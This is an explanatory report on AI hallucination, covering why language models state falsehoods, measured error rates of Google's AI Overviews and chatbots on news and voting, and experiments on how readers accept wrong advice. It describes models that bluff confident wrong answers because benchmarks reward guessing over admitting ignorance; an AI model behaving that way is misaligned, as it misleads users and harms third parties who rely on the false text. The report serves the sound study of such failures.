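# Harm from false but plausible AI text that readers do not check

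## What is false but plausible AI text, and whom can it harm?

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that writes text by predicting likely continuations of the text before it. Models of this kind run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also write the AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is false, and the false sentences usually look just like the true ones. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact without anyone intending the falsehood. The word is widely used, though it fits poorly because the system perceives nothing.

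False but plausible AI text can harm someone even when nobody lies or is especially foolish. In an invented example, a letting agent asks a model to summarise public records on a man who wants to rent a flat. One record concerns an eviction suit that a court dismissed in 2021. The summary gives the man's name, his old address and the year correctly, but includes the false claim that the court evicted him. The agent forwards the summary to the landlord, who lets the flat to somebody else.

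Computer scientists distinguish faithfulness errors, where the text departs from the source or request the model was given, from factualness errors, where it contradicts the facts, as Shao (2025) explains in *Beyond Misinformation*. The eviction sentence contains both errors. An answer is ungrounded if the sources it links to do not fully support it, even if it is true. The summary would be ungrounded if it linked to the court's docket and the docket showed a dismissal. A fabricated reference cites a paper, case or report that does not exist.

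### Why models hallucinate

Developers build a model in two stages, and both contribute to false but plausible text. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it gives high probability to the words that come next in an enormous body of text. Nothing in that text labels statements as true or false. The model gets good at whatever follows a pattern, such as spelling and grammar, and errors of that kind nearly vanish as models grow, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to sort millions of them into cats and dogs, but if the labels are the animals' dates of birth, it will always make mistakes, because the date can't be worked out from the picture. A model completing the words "She was born on" will still produce a date, since that is what usually follows.

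Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and the task is to mark each one valid or not. Any model can take the quiz: count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more probability than a fixed threshold. The theorem is then

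error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items marked wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday that never appeared in training, marking the quiz is little better than tossing a coin. The share marked wrongly approaches one half, so the error rate approaches one. The |V|/|E| term gives little relief, because each person has 364 wrong dates.

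As a corollary, a pretrained model should hallucinate on a share of such facts at least roughly as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give false answers about at least roughly 20% of them. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaning up the data would not solve the problem.

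The corollary does not explain why fabricated references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Published papers tend to appear many times, on web pages and in CVs and other papers' reference lists, so by the corollary they should be safe. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. The invented eviction seems closer to this sort of failure, since the correct outcome was in the folder.

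Developers try to correct all this in post-training, the second stage, where a model could learn to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a student who is unsure in an exam does better to bluff than to leave a blank. People learn outside school that bluffing has consequences, while models mostly face more exams. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points, then a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With no penalty, any guess that might be right is worthwhile, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues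 examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave a little.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show what this does to a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. By accuracy, the first model wins. (An error rate is the share of a stated set of answers that are false. It depends on which questions went in, and many of SimpleQA's are obscure, so 75% is no estimate for everyday use.)

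Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, which was to have each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers' scores imply that errors fell from about 28% to about 9% of questions. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who picks models by accuracy would reject the remedy.

Human ratings may also contribute to false but plausible text. Developers commonly tune models towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The same kind of tuning has also reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so its net effect is unclear.

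Researchers disagree less than it seems about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The proof counts any mismatch with the right answer as a failure, apparently including "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues do not count as hallucination. A model that rarely hallucinates is therefore possible if its makers and users accept that it will often decline to answer.

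### Why polish does not signal truth

Good prose has always been an imperfect sign of a human author's competence, because writing a clear, correctly formatted report took education and hours of work, and people who had put in the hours tended to know something about the subject. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied written job proposals on an online labour platform. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for workers with better proposals fell sharply, and the quality of a hired worker's proposal no longer predicted whether they would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more polished ones tended to have taken less effort.

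Readers may not have adjusted to fluent text that is false. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. Without any cue about the evidence, participants gave the fabrications an average score of 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. A study of this size could miss a small ability to tell the two apart, but it should have detected a large one.

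Format adds to the effect. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for health information online. It notes that a model's formal style can sound authoritative, and that its habitual lists imply completeness and an order of importance that nobody had worked out. The study was small, though the observation is easy to recognise. References to authority can also lack support. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes wording such as "according to the agency's official notice", which only suggests evidence, from a link to the notice, which a reader can open.

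The eviction summary is tidy and sober, might well include the phrase "according to court records", and gets most details right. An agent who recognises the name and the address has some reason to trust the next line, and would have good reason if a careful clerk had written the summary.

### What kind of wrong it is

Disinformation is intentional falsehood, so a person who has a model write fake news has produced disinformation. Honest human error is more similar to false but plausible AI text, but a clerk who misreads a docket at least has a belief about it, can often recall where the belief came from, and can answer a question with "I think so, let me look". Models have some usable internal signals of uncertainty, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes, but these signals too rarely show up in their text.

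Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, argues that hallucination is a distinct source of inaccuracy. Shao counts as misinformation any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause, so the category includes hallucinations. They differ from other misinformation because little human agency goes into the particular falsehood. Shao's framework arranges inaccuracies by how much control people have over them. People initiate some, by lying or by writing a flawed prompt, and influence others, for instance when a well-meant safety rule distorts an answer. They have the least control over hallucinations. The framework also divides the research into a supply side, which covers training data, the opaque training process and the filters that fail to catch errors, and a demand side, which covers why people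 believe the result and pass it on. The distinction matters in practice because fact-checking and similar remedies were developed for human communicators, who have motives and beliefs to address. Shao calls the framework provisional, and treats the idea that hallucinations are especially persuasive as a conjecture that still needs testing.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term careless speech for a response to a factual question that an average user would reasonably take as true, but that has at least one of these defects: factual errors or inventions, sources from a single viewpoint, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, no references, references that do not match the text, or inaccurate summaries of the sources. They attribute the carelessness to the company that designed the system, since a model cannot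 care about anything. This also separates careless speech from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech whose only aim is to convince. Developers do push models towards truth to some extent, alongside helpfulness, safety and profit, but Wachter and colleagues object that truth is only one of these goals.

The two accounts disagree about agency, and the evidence on training favours careless speech. Nobody chose the sentence about the eviction, but people did choose tests that reward guessing, which predictably leads to falsehoods across many outputs even though no single falsehood is predictable. Shao's account better describes the reader's situation, where it matters that there is no author to question.

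The category of careless speech has its own problems. Instances are hard to count because they include statements that are true but incomplete, and Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given output qualifies. They also focus mainly on the immediate harm of being misinformed and the slow, collective harm that occurs as small errors and majority views accumulate in public knowledge and become training data for later models. They set aside material losses to individuals, such as the rejected applicant's, because they hold that existing law already addresses them.

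### From error to harm

False AI text causes harm only after several things happen in turn. The model writes a false statement and somebody reads it. The reader does not check it, or checks and misses the error. The reader then acts on it or repeats it, and someone is harmed as a result. In the invented case, the agent reads the summary and forwards it without opening the docket. The landlord receives it from a professional, also fails to catch the error, and acts on it, so the applicant loses the flat. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives a rough estimate of expected harm.

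Skepticism, verification and reliance are separate reader responses to AI text, though studies often conflate them, according to Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Skepticism is recognising that a statement may be wrong and may need checking. Verification is checking it against a source other than the system that produced it. Reliance is letting the statement affect what one believes, writes or does.

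Any of these can occur without the others. The agent may think "these tools make mistakes" and forward the summary anyway. The agent may open the docket, see the word "eviction" in the case title, and close it satisfied, having checked the summary without catching the error. A landlord who discards everything written by AI does not rely on the false summary, but would also have discarded a correct one.

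Readers need a reason to be skeptical, and Blanchard and colleagues describe two: something odd in the answer, or knowledge that a type of content, such as figures or citations, is often wrong. The eviction sentence contains nothing odd, so only an agent who already knew that models get the outcomes of court cases wrong would have had a reason to doubt it.

Asking the same model again does not count as verification under this definition, though many people treat it as a check. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments described verifying answers, and 30% of those involved going back to the same model, for instance to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Repeating a question can help, because an answer that changes on each attempt is probably a guess. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy that works on this principle. But repetition cannot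 detect a false answer that the model gives every time, as Zhang and colleagues note about their own consistency test.

False AI text can harm three groups of people. Users, such as the agent, ask for the text. Downstream readers, such as the landlord, read AI text, or a document containing it, without having asked the system for it. Third parties, such as the applicant, are harmed by text they neither requested nor relied on. It can be unclear whether someone is a user or a downstream reader. For example, a person who searches Google and reads the AI Overview has asked a question, but perhaps not of an AI system. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features and only 64% realised it.

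False text may also affect a decision without anyone reading it. In a pipeline, where each program takes the previous one's output as its input, a screening program could turn the eviction sentence into a low score, and the landlord would see only the score.

The error can harm all three people in the example. The agent may lose a client, and the landlord has turned away a reliable tenant. The applicant loses the most. He would have spotted the error immediately, but he had the least chance to prevent the harm because nobody showed him the summary.

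## How often is the AI text that people read wrong?

The share of AI text that is false depends on the system, what people ask it and what counts as wrong. Google's AI Overviews are a sensible place to start because people see them without seeking out a chatbot. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July 2025 that they had passed two billion monthly users, according to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

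### The Oumi test of AI Overviews

At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi typed the 4,326 questions of the SimpleQA benchmark into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The newspaper's article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of AI Overviews were correct in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after the move to Gemini 3.

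*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. A program ran each search, took a screenshot of the Overview and collected the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the Overview with the known answer. Oumi's own checking model, HallOumi++, then judged whether the linked passages supported each claim. Oumi kept only Overviews whose links all led to a passage that the program could find. That left 1,609 in the Gemini 3 round, and the 91% figure applies to those.

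An Overview counted as "correct" if it answered the question, even if it also added a false detail. By that standard, the invented eviction summary would be correct if the question had been where the man used to live.

Some of the mistakes began with poor sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The Overview's three links were to a Facebook post with no date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another case, the Overview contradicted a correct source. It stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's own list of inductees, which includes him.

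Access to search seems to reduce errors. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, about three times the rate Oumi found for Overviews. The comparison is rough, because The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests Google was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3 in search.

### What the links are worth to a reader who checks

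The newspaper also reported that 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February. Webb's breakdown shows that these are percentages of all the Overviews compared, including the wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%. This comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi had a usable Overview and usable links in both rounds. The rise is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few questions, but they may not be typical of the rest. The evidence for the February level is stronger. In the larger set of 1,609, 57% of the correct Overviews contained at least one claim that the linked passages did not support.

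The quickest way to verify an Overview is to follow its links. This takes a minute if the linked page confirms the answer, but otherwise the reader has to start a new search and the Overview has saved no time. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asked Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive.

An unsupported claim is also only a weak sign that an Overview is wrong. Webb counted 4,876 separate claims, of which the links supported 67%. Webb's figures imply that if a reader checks a claim at random and the link supports it, there is about a 6% chance that the Overview got the question wrong. If the link does not support it, the chance is about 12%, or one in eight. A reader who keeps finding unsupported claims in answers that turn out to be right could reasonably stop treating missing support as a sign of trouble. A supporting link is also weak evidence that the Overview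 is right, since about half the claims in the wrong Overviews had support.

These figures may make the links look worse than they are. HallOumi++ compared claims only with the passage that Google's link pointed to, and the support may be elsewhere on the same page. Oumi's reported hand check of HallOumi++ was also small, covering 25 accurate Overviews, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi promotes tools for building such checkers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are needed.

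Some links that do support an answer lead to weak sources. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of the 5,380 sources in the test.

### "Tens of millions of errors an hour"

The most repeated figure from the newspaper's article is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation behind it is short:

errors per hour = searches per year × share that show an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong ÷ 8,760

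Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. If every search showed an AI Overview and 9% of Overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million errors an hour. But many searches show no Overview, as Ortiz points out. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a ceiling of 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. The same calculation gives that figure if half of all searches show an Overview. With hypothetical but plausible values of one search in five and a 2% error rate, the total falls to about 2.3 million an hour.

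The 9% figure is also doubtful as an everyday error rate. OpenAI's question writers kept a SimpleQA question only if one of two older models, GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, had answered it wrong, so the set is harder than most of what people type into Google, which pushes the error rate up. The writers also required a single undisputed answer that would not change over time, which rules out breaking news, where Overviews have also made errors. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased," directly above a Daily Mail headline about his death. SimpleQA probably overstates the overall error rate, though it could easily understate the rate for recent events.

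Google says that the study has "serious holes". Its strongest objection is that the questions do not reflect real searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, called that objection "somewhat valid" in an interview with Ortiz. Google also objects that some of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong, and it prefers its own fact-checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. A three-point difference is not trivial when the error rate is 9%, but it would not change the overall picture.

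The third objection is that one AI system graded another. This is a bigger problem for grounding, where HallOumi++ had to judge whether a passage supported a claim, than for correctness, where GPT-5 was given the right answer. Google may also answer the same search differently a few seconds later, so even a perfect grader would measure only an average.

In February 2026, roughly one Overview in eleven was wrong on obscure questions with definite answers, and most of the correct ones included something that their links did not support. The hourly total of wrong Overviews is probably in the millions at least, but tens of millions is near the top of the plausible range. Google could narrow that range by publishing error rates for a sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had released no comprehensive, independently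 verified accuracy data.

The Decoder raises a different problem. Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results, and web pages are sometimes wrong too. In a partial comparison from another area, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

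### News and voting

People also ask chatbots about the news, where answers are longer and harder to grade. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of AI assistants' answers to news questions. The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. It found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Only the 20% figure approximates how often the text was false. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

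The broadcasters are also an interested party, since the assistants summarise their journalism and the EBU used the study to press regulators to enforce existing law (EBU, 2025). The study extended BBC research from February 2025, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the work on a rolling basis.

In a newer test, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported that 90% of the same answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection".

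The consequences of an error are easier to see for voting rules. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including AI Overviews. The test used questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which avoids much of Google's objection to Oumi's test. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated on some stated fact. Of all the answers about how to vote, 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Across all questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

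Error rates varied widely by product. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Error rates do not include failures to answer, which were more common in Spanish. The same voting questions produced a refusal, a malfunction or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English.

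Other election tests have found higher error rates. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. The average cannot be inferred from this maximum. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that the British think tank Demos got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed identification at polling stations.

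### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which is designed to measure what a model can recall without search tools or documents (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). These conditions are quite unlike those of an AI Overview. The current version has 3,000 questions on law, health, business, software and other fields, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

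Its best-known result is the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it did not know, on 51% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. This does not mean that 51% of all its answers were false, because the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly.

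The two can be far apart, as in the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The table gives the same calculation for the two OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier, and adds the share of attempted answers that were wrong.

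| Model and test | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

The last column is the relevant one for a reader who already has an answer on the screen, because it shows what share of the answers given were wrong. For gpt-5-thinking-mini that share was more than half, which is much worse than its 26% suggests. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher "hallucination rate", but a far smaller share of its answers were false, although the two models were given different tests.

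A model that can answer few questions can also get a low rate if it declines to answer the rest. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The measure is still useful because it isolates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted it didn't know. OpenAI's models improved sharply on it in 2026, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. Both figures predate October, when Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, so they should not be compared directly with the 4% and the 8%.

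### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The figures above for Google's Gemini models (4%, 9%, 28% and 76%) can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 4% is a share of the questions that a late-2026 model failed to answer correctly, and the 9% is a share of Overviews on obscure trivia. The 28% comes from an earlier model working without search, and the 76% is mostly about sourcing. Together they don't show that Gemini is more accurate from memory than with search, or that it does worst on news. A rate of fabricated references would use yet another denominator, the number of references.

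The failure rate can depend more on how failure is defined than on which model is tested. In Forum AI's test, 36% of election answers failed, or 90% if bias and poor sources count as failures. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, 9% were wrong, but 61% were untrustworthy if every claim must have support. Comparisons are most reliable between products that answered the same questions and were marked the same way, such as Claude and ChatGPT on voting rules.

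None of these figures gives an error rate for the letting agent's task, which was to summarise documents the agent had supplied. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, that is closer to this task. It checks each finished document against the source files, and a document with a material hallucination earns no credit, however good the rest of it is.

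## How often do readers check, and what do they do with a wrong answer?

Six in ten US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results at least sometimes, according to *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. It is harder to find out what they do after reading one. Browsing records show what they click, surveys show what they think they do, and experiments show what happens when the answer is wrong.

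### What readers click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the searches of 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. Readers clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

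Pew had the web addresses its panel visited but not the pages as the panel saw them, so in April it ran the same searches again to find out which ones had a summary and what the summary linked to. It collected at most three links from each summary, although most summaries cited three or more, so it could have missed clicks on the rest. But the true figure could be 20% only if Pew had missed 19 out of every 20 clicks.

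The gap between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of searches with ten or more. Someone who types a whole question may only want a short answer anyway.

A field experiment avoids this problem. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, PPC Land reports. Each participant installed a browser extension, which removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen part of the group. The researchers' account in ProMarket covers two weeks of browsing in early 2026. When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Overviews therefore cause people to open fewer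 pages, which removes some accidental protection against wrong answers, because someone who opens a newspaper's page to find a date reads a source other than the AI system.

Chatbot users may open sources more often, at least when asked to judge the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of each answer, with no instructions about the references. On every system, students hovered over references and clicked them at rates below 25%. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Its answers had 9.5 references on average, so if those rates are shares of references rather than of answers, students opened about one link per ChatGPT answer.

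Twelve students do not represent everyone who uses a chatbot. They were probably less careful than usual because they had no use for the answers, though the instruction to judge accuracy should have made them more careful. Most systems still got satisfaction scores above four out of five, and the students rarely opened references, even on systems whose references were poor.

### What readers say they do

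People report much more clicking than Pew observed. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the US and the UK. Among those who had seen an AI answer in their search results in the previous week, 33% said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never.

The Reuters Institute describes these answers as broadly in line with tracking data, but the match is loose. Even if "often" means only one time in five and everyone who gave a different answer never clicks, readers would click about 7% of the time, seven times Pew's figure for links inside the summary. The two sources could roughly agree if people were also counting clicks on ordinary results, since Pew's total for both kinds of link is 9%. But one time in five is a low estimate for "often", so people probably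 overstate how much they click.

The polling company Ipsos got similar answers in the UK for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational version of search. The AOP has an interest in drawing attention to low figures because publishers lose visitors when readers don't click. The figures reflect what people said they would do, and are more likely to be too high than too low.

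In the Reuters Institute's survey, 46% of people who trust AI search answers say they always or often click through, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. Trusting readers may want more detail, or may have come to trust the answers because the pages they opened agreed with them. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of people see no need to click when they completely distrust a source, and about the same proportion see no need when they completely trust it. Low clicking among distrustful people may do no harm, because a reader who has already dismissed an answer has little reason to check it.

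Regular users also seem to click less. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves attributes this to complacency, but people who are satisfied with AI answers may also be more likely to become daily users.

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original news source. That is a little under half of the 9% who used chatbots for news. Among chatbot users who clicked, 51% wanted more detail. The Decoder reports that 44% clicked to verify facts and 43% to check the source.

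### Why clicks are a poor measure of checking

A reader can check an AI Overview without clicking anything. When Google's Overview denied that Hulk Hogan had died, readers could see the error from the newspaper headline directly below it. Other readers run a second search or go to a site they trust. One respondent told the Reuters Institute, "I went back and checked the responses from another source." Pew's method would record such a check as more searching or as leaving for another site. About two-thirds of all the searches Pew studied ended in one of those two ways, but the records don't show how many were checks.

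Pew's data alone are therefore consistent with almost any rate of checking up to about 74%, the share of visits after which the person kept browsing. The true rate is probably far lower, because people have many other reasons to keep browsing. Some people in the other 26% may also have checked, since Pew counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds.

Readers who click a link to check a claim can also miss an error. Oumi's test of AI Overviews showed that the linked page may be unclear or may not support the claim, and some readers may only skim it.

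To learn how many wrong answers people accept, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. The simplest way is to plant the errors.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

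The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

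The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These last two averages include puzzles for which people did not consult the chatbot. If having it available did not affect accuracy on those puzzles, then among people who consulted it, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points and correct advice raised it by about 46.

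Participants did not seem to notice the difference. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

Time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, participants who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed it 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a limit. The time limit did make people worse at solving puzzles on their own, but correct advice made up for much of that.

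In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The share of the chatbot's wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Because the researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The feedback may have mattered more, since people who could not solve the puzzles had no other way to discover that the chatbot was often wrong.

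People given money and feedback rejected more wrong advice, but the advice was no less damaging relative to working alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 45.5% of puzzles right, compared with 30.7% for the others. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the difference was larger, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. Accuracy with wrong advice was therefore about 19 points lower than accuracy alone for people given money and feedback, and about 12 points lower for the others. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that money and feedback narrowed the gap.

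### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people declined to answer, which the puzzle experiments did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

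In the first experiment, people without AI left the answer blank or said they didn't know in 36% of responses, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had written earlier. The shares were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The remaining three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the results as shares of all responses.

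| How people got the AI advice | Money at stake? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes, explained once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes, with a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
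| Shown automatically | Yes, with a reminder at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three experiments, accuracy with no money at stake was 27.5% for people without AI and 9.2% for people with it. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone. The researchers asked about confidence only in the first experiment. With no money at stake, confidence rose from 30 on a 100-point scale without AI to 76 with it, although only a tenth of the answers with AI were correct.

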